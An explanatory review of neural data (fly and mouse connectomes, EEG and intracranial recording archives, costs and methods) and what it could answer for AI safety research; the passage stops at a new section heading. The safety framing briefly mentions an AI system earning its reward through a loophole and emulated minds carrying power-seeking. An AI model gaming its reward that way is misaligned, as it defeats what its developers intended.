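# Connectomics, electrophysiology and other neural data for AI safety research: what exists and what it could answer

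## Neural measurements and the safety questions put to them

Neural data are measurements of nervous systems. They include maps of how nerve cells connect (connectomics), recordings of their electrical activity (electrophysiology), films of glowing cells under a microscope, catalogues of the genes each cell uses, and scans of living people. Neuroscientists collect them mainly to understand the brain and treat its diseases. Some researchers also argue that the same data could help make artificial intelligence safer. The fullest statement of that view is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a roadmap by fifteen researchers. It starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and often cooperate.

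Mineault and colleagues concede that people also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. They propose copying only selected properties of the brain, such as robust perception. Nobody yet knows whether the good properties can be separated that cleanly from the bad ones.

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends its own. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses. When a person sees a face, some neurons spike more and others less, and the pattern of activity that encodes the face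 is called a representation of it. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out a computation, such as the neurons that make a fly jump when it sees a looming shadow. AI researchers use "representation" and "circuit" in much the same sense for artificial neural networks.

### Brain data beside an AI model's internals

An artificial neural network consists of simple arithmetic units. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Its activations are the values the units take for a particular input. Interpretability researchers, who explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, can read every weight and record every activation. They can also overwrite a single activation and run the model again with everything else unchanged. Neuroscientists have a rough counterpart to each of these abilities.

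The connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, is at best a partial counterpart to an artificial network's weights. Electron microscopes, the standard tool, show where neurons touch. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that the images contain very little chemical information, such as which neurotransmitter a synapse releases, which receptors are on the other side, and which channels are in the membrane. Those details determine whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. An interpretability researcher would be in a similar position with a list of a network's connections but only hints of their signs and sizes. Neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through tissue, also bypass the synapses and change how whole populations of neurons respond. Finally, the wiring alone does not reveal how a given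 neuron responds to its inputs, whereas every unit in an artificial network follows a formula that its designers wrote down.

To map a brain at this resolution, technicians fix, slice and image it after the animal's death, so nobody can then observe it working. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets with both the activity and the wiring of one individual as "exceptionally rare".

Neural recordings correspond to an AI model's activations, but they miss most of the neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-spike precision, in any species. Unrecorded neurons drive the recorded ones, and very different circuits can produce the same observed activity, so passive recordings often fail to determine the parameters of a circuit model, however long they run. Recordings are also noisy. An AI model can return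 the same activations every time it processes the same input, but a mouse may be sleepier or looking elsewhere on its second trial, so experimenters have to average over repeats.

Perturbing an animal's neurons resembles intervening on a model's activations. In optogenetics, experimenters make chosen neurons sensitive to light, use light to switch them on or off, and watch what changes elsewhere. This separates causes from correlations, as overwriting a model's activations does. The control is coarser, however, because light usually raises or lowers a neuron's activity without setting it to an exact value, and experimenters cannot return the animal to its earlier state and try again. Researchers have begun to work towards stimulating every neuron in *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Mineault and colleagues call the step to larger animals "highly non-trivial".

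### Five questions

In 2018 the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed a scheme that sorts technical safety problems under three headings, and Mineault and colleagues adopt it:

- **Robustness** means that a system responds safely to inputs it has not met before, including hostile ones. It also covers knowing what it does not know.
- **Specification** means that a system does what people mean and not merely what they wrote. A system that earns its reward through a loophole fails here.
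- **Assurance** means that people can verify that a system works as intended, by looking inside it or by monitoring it in use.

They add a label, simulation, for proposals to copy a human mind along with all its safety-relevant properties. Such a copy would be relevant to all three headings. Most of what safety researchers want from neural data is covered by five questions, which fit the scheme as follows.

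| Question | Heading | Matching proposals in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How do brains perceive robustly? | Robustness | Reverse-engineer sensory systems |
| 2. How do brains build innate social drives and tie them to learned concepts? | Specification | Infer the brain's loss functions (the quantities it learns to minimise); retrace the evolution of safe behaviour in training |
| 3. Do interpretability methods recover true mechanisms? | Assurance | Apply neuroscience methods to AI models, and the reverse |
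| 4. Can brain signals convey human judgements that behaviour does not? | Specification, robustness | Fine-tune AI systems on brain data |
| 5. Would an emulated brain be a safer form of AI? | Simulation | Build biophysically detailed models or embodied digital twins |

The question about perception concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly to people, so that an AI model gets them wrong. If researchers could learn from recordings of visual cortex why people resist these changes better, engineers might build the same protection into artificial vision. One approach is to train a digital twin, a network that predicts how the recorded neurons would respond to new inputs. Researchers can test it for far longer than they can test a live animal. An essay in The Transmitter includes human resistance to adversarial examples among the safety-relevant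 parts of cognition that science has characterised poorly, along with how people balance competing rewards and how they simulate one another's minds.

The genome builds in the basis of innate drives, such as hunger or care for others, yet these drives attach to things no genome could anticipate. For example, a person can feel ashamed of an email. AI developers face a similar task when they try to turn a crude training signal into a stable concern for people. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne object that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of outward behaviour. They would like to know how the brain develops such concern from innate drives. But the blocks of mammalian brain that electron microscopists have imaged so far are cubic millimetres of cortex, and the structures most relevant to reward,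 self-control and sociality lie deeper. Even with a complete map of those structures, engineers would need further work to derive a reward function they could write down.

The third question concerns using neural data to test safety researchers' own tools. An interpretability method may return a neat but false account of a model, and researchers have no known correct explanation of a large language model to compare it with. In a brain, they can sometimes check an account drawn from recordings against the wiring, or against what happens when they silence the neurons in question. They can also run neuroscience's methods on an artificial network, where they can observe everything, and see what the methods miss. But few brain circuits have an agreed explanation to test the tools against.

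The case for reading judgements from the brain, rather than asking people to state them, is that behaviour provides limited information about what is in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It reproduces the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one, because the diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. Brain recordings might provide more. However, Mineault and colleagues, discussing digital twins of whole animals, list the premise that brain data constrain a model more than behaviour does among the assumptions that are hard to evaluate. A noisy scalp signal could easily contain less information about a judgement than a person's answer to a direct question.

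A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics. The approach appeals to some safety researchers because a copy of a human mind might have human values, though it might also have human aggression and power-seeking. A workshop cited by Mineault and colleagues rated it potentially the most impactful neuroscience-related approach to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

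Several of these questions involve making an AI system perceive or act more like a person, which may also make it more capable, and so more dangerous if its aims are wrong. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically raising capability. The two are hard to separate. Robust vision, for example, is useful to both a surgical robot and an autonomous weapon.

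### Resolution, coverage and invasiveness

How well a dataset suits any of these questions depends on the method used to collect it. Spatial resolution is the size of the smallest structure a method can distinguish, such as a block of tissue, a neuron or a synapse. Temporal resolution is the shortest time interval it can distinguish, and detecting individual spikes requires a resolution of about a millisecond. Coverage is the share of a brain's neurons that a method measures in one animal. Invasiveness is the damage or intrusion the measurement involves, from none to the animal's death. The neuron counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

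| Method | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution | Coverage | Invasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp electrodes (EEG) | Large populations | Milliseconds, but no single spikes | Broad, with no individual neurons | None |
| Functional MRI | Small blocks of tissue | Seconds | Whole brain, with no individual neurons | None |
| Electrode probes | Single neurons | Single spikes | Hundreds to several thousand neurons | Surgery |
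| Calcium imaging | Single neurons | Slower than spikes | Nearly all of a larval zebrafish brain; about a million cortical neurons in mice | Usually genetic modification; surgery in mice |
| Voltage imaging | Single neurons | Single spikes | Up to tens of thousands of neurons | As for calcium imaging |
| Electron microscopy | Single synapses | None (a still image) | Whole brains of small animals | Death |

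No row of the table is strong in every column, largely for physical reasons. The skull and scalp blur electric fields, so an electrode outside the head picks up the summed activity of a great many neurons. To isolate one cell, an experimenter has to place a metal electrode within a fraction of a millimetre of it, and each additional probe displaces more tissue. Optical imaging avoids metal probes, but brain tissue scatters light, so whole-brain imaging works best in small transparent animals. A microscope that scans more neurons also returns to each of them less often. *OmniMouse* (2026) draws on more than 2.3 million single-neuron recordings from the visual cortex of 73 mice, at 6 to 14 images per second. That rate is fast enough to show which neurons respond to a film clip but far too slow to separate individual spikes.

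For ethical reasons, surgeons put electrodes inside a person's head only when there is a medical need, so most of the finest-grained data come from mice, fish and flies. Studies of human judgement usually have to rely on lower-resolution methods.

Low coverage would matter less if the activity of different neurons were largely redundant. Mineault and colleagues estimated how many independent patterns of activity existing recordings contain. They found roughly 30 in *C. elegans*, a tenth of its neuron count, and hundreds in larval zebrafish, less than 0.1% of theirs. For mice they extrapolated to between 10,000 and a million, a hundredfold range. If these estimates are right, a sparse sample of neurons might represent a whole brain fairly well. But an animal that sees dull stimuli and does little will show fewer patterns than its brain can produce. A rare state that matters for safety, such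 as panic or aggression, could be missing from the recordings.

### What the open archives hold

Neuroscientists share a good deal of their data through online archives. DANDI holds cell-level recordings, OpenNeuro holds mostly scans and scalp recordings of people, and iEEG.org specialises in recordings from electrodes inside patients' skulls. Across these archives and some large stand-alone datasets, Mineault and colleagues counted around 100,000 hours of recordings, and roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours from animals. (A thousand neurons recorded for two hours make two thousand neuron-hours.) Human intracranial recordings supplied the most hours, because hospitals monitor epilepsy patients continuously, typically for a week. Ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, held more than 94% of DANDI's neuron-hours.

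DANDI has grown quickly. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* put it at over 400 datasets and 350 terabytes in 2025; *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* reports more than 800 datasets, about 885 terabytes and about 12,000 subjects from 21 species. None of these figures measures neuron-hours, so they don't show whether the concentration has eased. A single project, the International Brain Laboratory's map of activity across the mouse brain, took up 68.7 tebibytes in February 2026, according to the DANDI Archive's *Public Dandisets*. The map pools more than 600,000 neurons from 279 regions in 139 mice, according to *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a review that also cautions that simple tasks in head-fixed animals probably miss the complexity of natural, freely moving behaviour.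 This is a serious limit for the question about social drives, because a head-fixed mouse has little opportunity for social behaviour.

Archives of human data have also grown. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* reported over 600 datasets from more than 20,000 participants. A later count in cohort-creator's *Accessible datasets* found 982 datasets, 759 of them with MRI, and 42,233 participants. DABI's *Data Archive for the BRAIN Initiative*, which specialises in invasive recordings, lists 1,640 participants and only 11 terabytes of data. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025), the American programme that funds several of these archives, reports nearly 12 petabytes of data from its projects, held in what it calls fragmented systems.

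Scalp EEG is now the largest source of neural data by hours. *EEGDash* (2026), a catalogue of public recordings, listed 126,672 hours from 43,911 participants on 10 October 2026, more than the roadmap's estimate for all kinds of neural data combined. About a fifth of those hours are muscle recordings, but datasets that include EEG account for 113,344 hours. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes an effort to gather as much public EEG as possible for training AI models. It collected about 92,000 hours, of which 79,910 passed screening. Nearly two thirds of the screened hours come from two clinical sources, Temple University Hospital's archive and a set of intensive-care recordings. Few of those patients were making moral choices or rating a chatbot's answers, so the total overstates how much of the data could help answer the question about human judgements. More hours did not always improve performance,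 even on ordinary EEG tasks. The fitted performance curves for the two smaller model sizes peaked near 22,000 and 40,000 hours.

"Publicly available" can also mean several things. Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026), in *EEGDash Corpus*, traced the 61,415 hours of recordings used to train another EEG model, REVE, and found that over 80% came from four clinical archives that require registration or a data agreement and restrict redistribution. They could repackage 14,075 hours for general release, 65% of which came from one study of memory. Counting each electrode's signal separately, this public portion kept an estimated 79% of the training material, because research caps carry many more electrodes than clinical ones. They then retrained REVE on the public portion and scored both versions on seven tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the network's internals frozen,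 the retrained model scored 0.331 and the original 0.333. After fine-tuning, the retrained model scored 0.273, against a published 0.325 for the original, although the original scored only 0.301 when they reran it through the same scoring software.

Models of invasive recordings are trained on less data than EEG models. *iBrain* (2026) combines 3,950 hours of recordings from electrodes in or on the brain, mainly from people, with 3,209 hours of spike recordings. The total is less than a tenth of what the EEG modellers had after screening.

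## Wiring diagrams from microscopy and sequencing

Nearly every connectome so far has come from an electron microscope. A laboratory preserves a brain, slices it, photographs the slices, lines up the photographs, traces each cell through them and corrects the tracing. The largest brain map to date by neuron count covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the map was made. HHMI's Janelia Research Campus in Virginia led the project, which included Google and the University of Cambridge. *Cell* published the final version of the paper in September 2026.

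### From a dissected brain to a list of connections

Dead tissue decays quickly, so technicians first fix it by soaking it in chemicals that preserve its structure. They also stain it with heavy metals, which make the cell membranes stand out in the images. A flaw at this stage can spoil years of later work. Janelia's team dissected hundreds of five-day-old male flies, keeping each brain attached to the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. They examined 44 specimens closely with X-rays and chose the best one.

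Electrons penetrate only a short way into tissue, so a microscope has to image a brain one thin layer at a time. Many laboratories cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Janelia's team instead used a heated knife to cut the fly's nervous system into 66 slabs, each 20,000 nanometres thick. A microscope scanned the surface of a slab, an ion beam shaved off about 8 nanometres, and the microscope scanned the fresh surface underneath. Over 13 months, seven machines produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue.

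Software then has to align the images into one continuous volume, but the tissue does not quite meet at the cuts between slabs. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* quotes Michał Januszewski of Google explaining that his team uses a generative AI model to redraw the tissue as if the seams were not there. The neck was harder to align because technicians had sliced the brain and the nerve cord in different directions, and the two cut faces met at an angle of about 25 degrees. The team warped the images to close the join, and made the warping fade out with distance from the join because proofreaders had already started on the brain.

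Segmentation software groups voxels that belong to the same cell. Google's flood-filling networks start from a point inside a cell and spread outwards, classifying neighbouring voxels at each step as part of the same object or not. Separate networks detect synapses. Berg and colleagues checked these against 114 small cubes of tissue in which people had marked every synapse. About 82% of the detections were correct, and the networks found about 81% of the marked synapses. Another network uses the appearance of a neuron's output sites to predict which of seven neurotransmitters the neuron releases. The team trained it on neurons whose transmitters were already known from experiments.

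The segmentation always contains mistakes. A false split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a false merge joins two neurons into one. Proofreaders at Janelia began by attaching loose cell bodies to their fibres. They then separated the large false merges, traced the main branches of each neuron and added smaller fragments to them. Much of the later work consisted of yes-or-no decisions about whether two touching fragments belonged together. Twenty-nine proofreaders worked on the job over three years, for a total of 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour for each of the 166,691 neurons.

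Even so, the proofreaders could not check every fragment. They tried to place all those with at least 100 connections, or at least 50 in some regions. To handle some of the rest, *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a model that learns from proofreaders' past decisions. For the male fly, the team used it to attach about 200,000 small fragments without human review, at an estimated error rate of 3%. Berg and colleagues estimate that this saved about 4 person-years of work. But the share of connections with both ends attached to a neuron rose by only about 1.3%, because each fragment has so few synapses. The finished dataset still has 84.6 million loose fragments.

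### Why reports of the male fly's connections differ

Reports on the male fly give different connection counts because of those loose fragments. *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* (The New Indian Express) gives more than 300 million, whereas *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives 125 million and *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (UKRI) gives 124 million.

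Both sets of figures come from the same data. The software detected 46 million output sites facing 312 million receiving sites, since a single output site in a fly usually contacts several partners. Berg and colleagues report that both ends belong to proofread neurons in 40.1% of these contacts, which works out to about 125 million. In most of the others, the receiving end lies on a twig that nobody has traced to a cell. Proofread neurons account for 94% of output sites but only 42% of receiving sites.

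The larger figure is the better estimate of how many synaptic contacts a fly has, because the software's false detections and misses roughly cancel out. Researchers can use only the 125 million contacts to study which neuron influences which. These connect 25.6 million pairs of neurons, with an average of about five contacts per pair.

The effect of the missing 60% of contacts depends on how the gaps are distributed. If each contact had an independent 40% chance of appearing in the map, a connection made of a single contact would be missing 60% of the time, but a connection made of ten would be missing only 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the power of 10). The actual gaps are uneven, since one loose twig can carry several contacts and some brain regions are more complete than others. An analysis that depends on the absence of a weak connection is therefore risky, even in the best connectome available.

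### The size of the data

Projects on mammals often use voxels that measure 4 by 4 nanometres across the face of a section and 40 nanometres deep, the thickness of the section itself. Each voxel then takes up 640 cubic nanometres. A cubic millimetre contains 10^18 cubic nanometres, so the number of voxels in it is

10^18 ÷ 640 ≈ 1.6 × 10^15.

At one byte per voxel, that is 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes, for a piece of tissue the size of a grain of coarse sand. Imaging a whole mouse brain, which has a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, at the same settings would produce about 660 to 720 petabytes.

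Zanichelli and colleagues give a somewhat higher figure for the mouse, about 1,000 petabytes (an exabyte), although they assume coarser voxels, 10 nanometres on each side. One byte per voxel would produce less than half of that, so they seem to allow for more than one copy of the raw image. They estimate 2 to 2.8 million petabytes for a human brain. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, says that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than a billion dollars. AI-based compression has shrunk such images by up to 128 times, which would reduce the mouse data to 5 or 6 petabytes. But compression that strong has to discard detail, and nobody can image the tissue again to recover it.

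Imaging speed is also a constraint. Janelia's seven microscopes would need more than 5,000 years to image a mouse brain at the speed they imaged the fly brain. Mouse projects use faster instruments, including microscopes that scan with many electron beams at once. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains* that about 20 suitable microscopes, running day and night, could image a mouse brain in five years.

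### What researchers have mapped so far

The table lists the main synapse-level datasets. Synapse counts from different species are not strictly comparable, because each output site in a fly has several partners, while one in a mammal usually has a single partner.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 | About 5,000 | 1986, with about ten datasets now | Open |
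| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | 2023 | Open |
| Adult female fly, brain (FlyWire) | About 140,000 | About 50 million | 2024 | Open, through the Codex website |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 125 million between proofread neurons; 312 million detected | September 2026 | Open, including the raw images |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | About 100,000 | No final count; proofreading continues | From 2022 | Partly open |
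| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ (MICrONS) | About 120,000 | 523 million, detected automatically | 2025 | Open |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | About 150 million, detected automatically | 2024 | Open |

Researchers can now trace a path from the sense organs to the muscles, synapse by synapse, in flies but in no other animal with complex behaviour. A second team published a complete wiring diagram of a female fly's brain and nerve cord in *Nature* in June 2026, and it is free to use, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. This makes the fly the most promising animal for checking interpretability methods against known wiring.

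Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so experimenters can film activity across most of the brain before they fix and slice it. The adult fly datasets lack such recordings. Januszewski and Jain report a preliminary open dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, that combines whole-brain activity with the structure of the same fish's brain. They also expect a fully proofread zebrafish map and a dataset that adds the neurons' molecular types. Until proofreaders finish, a connection missing from one of these maps may only be a tracing error.

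For mammals, researchers have wiring diagrams of only fragments of the brain. The human sample, from the temporal cortex of one woman, is less than a millionth of a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Other laboratories can still use it, and more than 200 papers have cited the reconstruction, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. But many of the axons (output fibres) in a cubic millimetre of cortex come from cells outside it, so even perfect proofreading would leave the origin of many inputs unknown.

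### Do neurons with similar responses connect to each other?

MICrONS, the mouse dataset, is the best example of what researchers can learn from neural activity and wiring recorded in the same animal. Experimenters used calcium imaging to record the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then found many of the same cells in electron microscope images of the tissue.

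The MICrONS researchers found that neurons with similar responses connect more often than neurons with different ones, a pattern they call "like-to-like". Earlier experiments had shown this for neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex. The new data extended the finding to connections across layers of the cortex and between visual areas, including those from later areas to earlier ones.

Similar neurons might connect only because their fibres run close together. To rule this out, the researchers compared connected pairs with pairs whose fibres came close enough to touch but formed no synapse. They also used a digital twin of the recorded neurons to separate what each neuron responds to, such as a particular texture or edge, from where in the visual field it responds. After accounting for proximity, they found that similarity in what the neurons responded to predicted which pairs had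 connected, but similarity in where they responded did not.

The pattern also appeared in recurrent artificial neural networks that the team trained on a simple classification task. Removing like-to-like connections from these networks reduced performance more than removing random ones. That suggests the pattern is useful, though nobody has done the equivalent experiment in a mouse. The finding is a statistical tendency across many pairs of neurons, so nobody can use it to work out what a given neuron does from its wiring alone. It also leaves open whether neurons connect because they respond alike or come to respond alike because they are connected.

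### What a connectome costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of connectomics per neuron has fallen from $16,500 in 2025 dollars for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At that rate, the worm's 302 neurons would have cost about $5 million in total, mostly for labour. The project took more than ten years. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly paper, recalled that researchers in Cambridge bought a large computer to trace the worm automatically, found after about two years that it was nowhere near powerful enough, and went back to photographic prints and coloured markers.

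A fly connectome costs more in total but much less per neuron. Balwit puts the cost for the female fly brain at over $40 million, or nearly $290 for each of its 140,000 neurons. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so at the zebrafish rate of $100 per neuron, its connectome would cost about $7 billion. That could be too low, because mouse neurons are larger and their branches extend much further.

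The most widely quoted cost estimate for a mouse connectome comes from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. In Payne's adaptation of it, imaging costs $300 million over five years, aligning and segmenting the images costs $400 million a year for two years, and proofreading costs $7 to 21 billion in total. Payne also gives a proofreading rate of $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which works out at $14 to 30 billion, so the estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude. His statement that proofreading takes more than 95% of the budget holds only at the top of the $7 to 21 billion range. At $7 billion, the share is about 86%.

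Work on real mouse tissue suggests why the cost would be so high. E11 Bio (2025), the non-profit research group that Payne founded, cites a study in which thoroughly tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons took years of human revision and more than a million manual corrections, or over 650 per neuron. E11 Bio is developing a technique to reduce this work, so it has an interest in emphasising the problem, but other laboratories agree that proofreading is the bottleneck.

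### Better tracing software

The most direct way to reduce proofreading is to make fewer errors in the automated reconstruction. PATHFINDER, a system from Google researchers and their colleagues, segments the images, then tries different ways of joining the fragments and checks whether each resulting shape looks like a plausible neuron. In a test on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier system.

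Its developers calculate that this would speed up the proofreading of a whole mouse brain by up to 84 times, compared with earlier estimates. If they are right and cost fell in proportion, the $7 to 21 billion proofreading cost would fall to $83 to 250 million, less than the estimated cost of imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that the latest methods bring proofreading down to about the cost of imaging, though for volumes of about a cubic millimetre. The error reduction was measured, but the 84-fold speedup is extrapolated from a small piece of cortex to an entire brain, where axons run much further and the software can make more errors with each extra millimetre.

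Google Research has since made a smaller gain by adding artificially generated neuron shapes to its training data, which reduced reconstruction errors by 4.4%. It expects this to save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading effort is proportional to errors, these figures imply that a mouse brain would take about 3,600 person-years without the improvement, about 80 times what the male fly took. That would be expensive, but well within the means of a large international project.

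Software can also take over some of the proofreaders' decisions. In 2025 tests, general-purpose AI models chose the correct way to repair a split 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they struggled to spot false merges. In 2026 a specialised model, trained on more than 700,000 expert decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, reached human-level accuracy. These results measure accuracy on individual decisions. A small error rate may still leave a badly flawed map, because one uncaught false merge can attach thousands of synapses to the wrong cell.

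### Swollen tissue and protein barcodes

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that researchers can image it with a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent in a nappy, anchor the tissue's proteins to the gel and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions, moving apart structures that were too close together for a light microscope to separate. Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes. They also show colour, so researchers can attach fluorescent labels to particular molecules and see where they are.

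E11 Bio's PRISM technique uses those colours to help software tell neurons apart. Harmless viruses carry the genes for a set of small protein tags into the brain, and each neuron produces a random selection of the tags. After expanding the tissue, technicians repeatedly wash it with antibodies that stick to specific tags and photograph it after each wash. The combination of tags in a cell serves as its barcode. If two pieces of axon lie on either side of a damaged section, the software can check whether their barcodes match instead of relying on their shapes.

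In late 2024 the group had 18 tags. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2^18, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If all were equally likely, more than a third of the 120,000 neurons in the MICrONS volume would share a barcode with at least one other neuron there. Real tags would be spread less evenly, so more neurons would share barcodes. A barcode can still help if it differs from those of nearby cells, which the software is likely to confuse. For whole brains, Payne hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations.

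So far, E11 Bio has used PRISM in a pilot study on part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Payne reports that segmentation models perform significantly better with barcodes than with greyscale images, but that much work remains before proofreading stops being the bottleneck. Payne expects light microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, and the whole approach to cut the cost of mapping a brain at least 100-fold. According to Balwit, E11 Bio aims to map a mouse brain for $100 million, but nobody yet knows how much labour the barcodes will save.

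Laboratories have demonstrated most of the necessary techniques separately. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, expansion has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace every neuron in a sample of mouse cortex. High-throughput systems have imaged entire expanded mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. A whole-brain project would need to combine that speed with the finer resolution and the barcodes.

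If the combination works, it would lower the cost of mapping and also capture some of the chemistry missing from electron microscope images, because the same cycles of staining can mark ion channels or cell types. For researchers interested in how the brain generates social drives, a wiring diagram with labelled cell types would be considerably more useful than a cheaper unlabelled one.

### X-rays and sequencing

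X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so a laboratory using them could cut a brain into far fewer slices and have fewer joins to repair. Researchers have used X-rays from synchrotrons (large particle accelerators) to image whole brains in enough detail to show cells. In separate work under specialised laboratory conditions, others have reached a resolution finer than 40 nanometres, which is enough to see individual synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the technique as still emerging and report no map that combines synaptic resolution with whole-brain coverage.

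*Sequencing the Connectome* (2012) proposed mapping connections without images, by giving every neuron a unique genetic barcode and reading the connections with a DNA sequencer. Sequencing was already fast, and its price was falling steeply. Software can make many errors when it traces an axon across a brain, but a barcode stays the same however far it travels from the cell body. The difficult part was bringing together the barcodes of two connected neurons.

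*Connectome-seq*, which a group led by Boxuan Zhao at the University of Illinois published in *Nature Methods* in 2026, does this with engineered proteins that carry RNA barcodes to the synapses. The researchers break up the tissue and collect synaptosomes, which are synapses that have pinched off with both sides still attached. If one synaptosome contains the barcodes of neurons A and B, those neurons were connected. The researchers also sequence the cells' nuclei to identify the type of neuron each barcode belongs to.

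The group tested the method on the mouse pontocerebellar circuit, which links the brainstem to the cerebellum. Scientific Frontline's *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain* (2026) reports that they mapped more than 1,000 neurons and found previously undescribed connections. They also recovered known connections, a basic check that the method works. Zhao expects the method to help explain circuit failures in neurodegenerative disease and to guide treatments, but those applications have yet to be demonstrated.

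A thousand neurons is a small sample of a mouse brain. Sequencing also does not record the shape of a neuron or the position of each synapse along its branches, which affect how strongly the synapse acts. *Rabies virus-based barcoded neuroanatomy resolved by single-cell RNA and in situ sequencing*, which describes a related method, calls electron microscopy the gold standard for identifying synapses. Barcode methods look better suited to comparing many animals or surveying long-range connections between cell types than to mapping one brain completely.

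### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Electron microscope images reveal little about the strength of a synapse, so researchers commonly use the number of synapses between two neurons as a measure of the connection's strength. The count probably carries some information, since simulations built on the fly connectome have predicted how certain neurons respond. But synapses also differ in how readily they release neurotransmitter and how strongly the receiving cell reacts. Patrick Mineault, lead author of the NeuroAI roadmap, warns in Balwit's article that "we can't always infer the strength of a connection from its static shape".

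The missing receptor data also matter, because a transmitter's effect depends on the receptor it binds to. Glutamate, for instance, excites most of its targets in a mammal's brain but often inhibits them in a fly's. Software that guesses the transmitter from an image therefore supplies only part of what a modeller needs. Berg and colleagues label a neuron's transmitter "unclear" if the neuron has too few output sites or the software's confidence is low.

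They do the same for every neuron that, according to the software, releases serotonin or octopamine, because they had too little data to validate those predictions. Both chemicals are neuromodulators, which influence states such as arousal and aggression and also act outside the synapses that the map records. In the worm, stimulating neurons one at a time produced responses that the wiring did not predict. Omitting neuromodulators is a particular problem for safety research, because motivation and social behaviour depend heavily on them.

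A connectome also lacks the brain's learning rules, the processes by which experience strengthens or weakens synapses, so it is at best roughly like an AI model's final weights without the training algorithm. Explaining how an innate drive becomes attached to a new concept requires knowing how the wiring changes, and a preserved brain shows it at only one moment. Other evidence can help fill this gap. Januszewski and Jain describe a study, led by Columbia University, of a region in the elephantnose fish's hindbrain that learns to predict sensory signals. The study combined the region's wiring with other information to build what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. Their own group contributed to the study, and the region is a small and unusually regular part of one fish's brain.

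Finally, a map of one animal doesn't show how its brain differs from others of the same species. In the male fly's right optic lobe, Janelia's team could not find a type of visual neuron that the female map had on both sides. This could easily have been mistaken for a difference between the sexes. When they completed the left lobe, they found the neuron there and concluded that the right side had probably developed abnormally. They estimate that fewer than 1% of neurons in each half of the brain are missing in this way.

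Because of such accidents, Berg and colleagues advise researchers to compare cell types across animals rather than individual neurons. This works well in flies, where they matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to types from earlier maps. Experience can also change the wiring, even in circuits for innate behaviour, and measuring its effects would require several animals with different histories. Worm researchers have about ten connectomes to compare. In mammals, mapping a single cubic millimetre with electron microscopy takes so much effort that comparing brain areas, or healthy animals with diseased ones, is impractical, according to *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits*.

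## Electrical recordings from inside the brain

Connectomes have to come from dead brains. To record neurons in a living brain, neuroscientists use electrodes, fine conductors that pick up changes in voltage. The inside of a resting neuron is roughly 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. During a spike, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and the inside briefly becomes positive. An electrode detects more of this change the closer it is to the cell.

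### Electrodes at different scales

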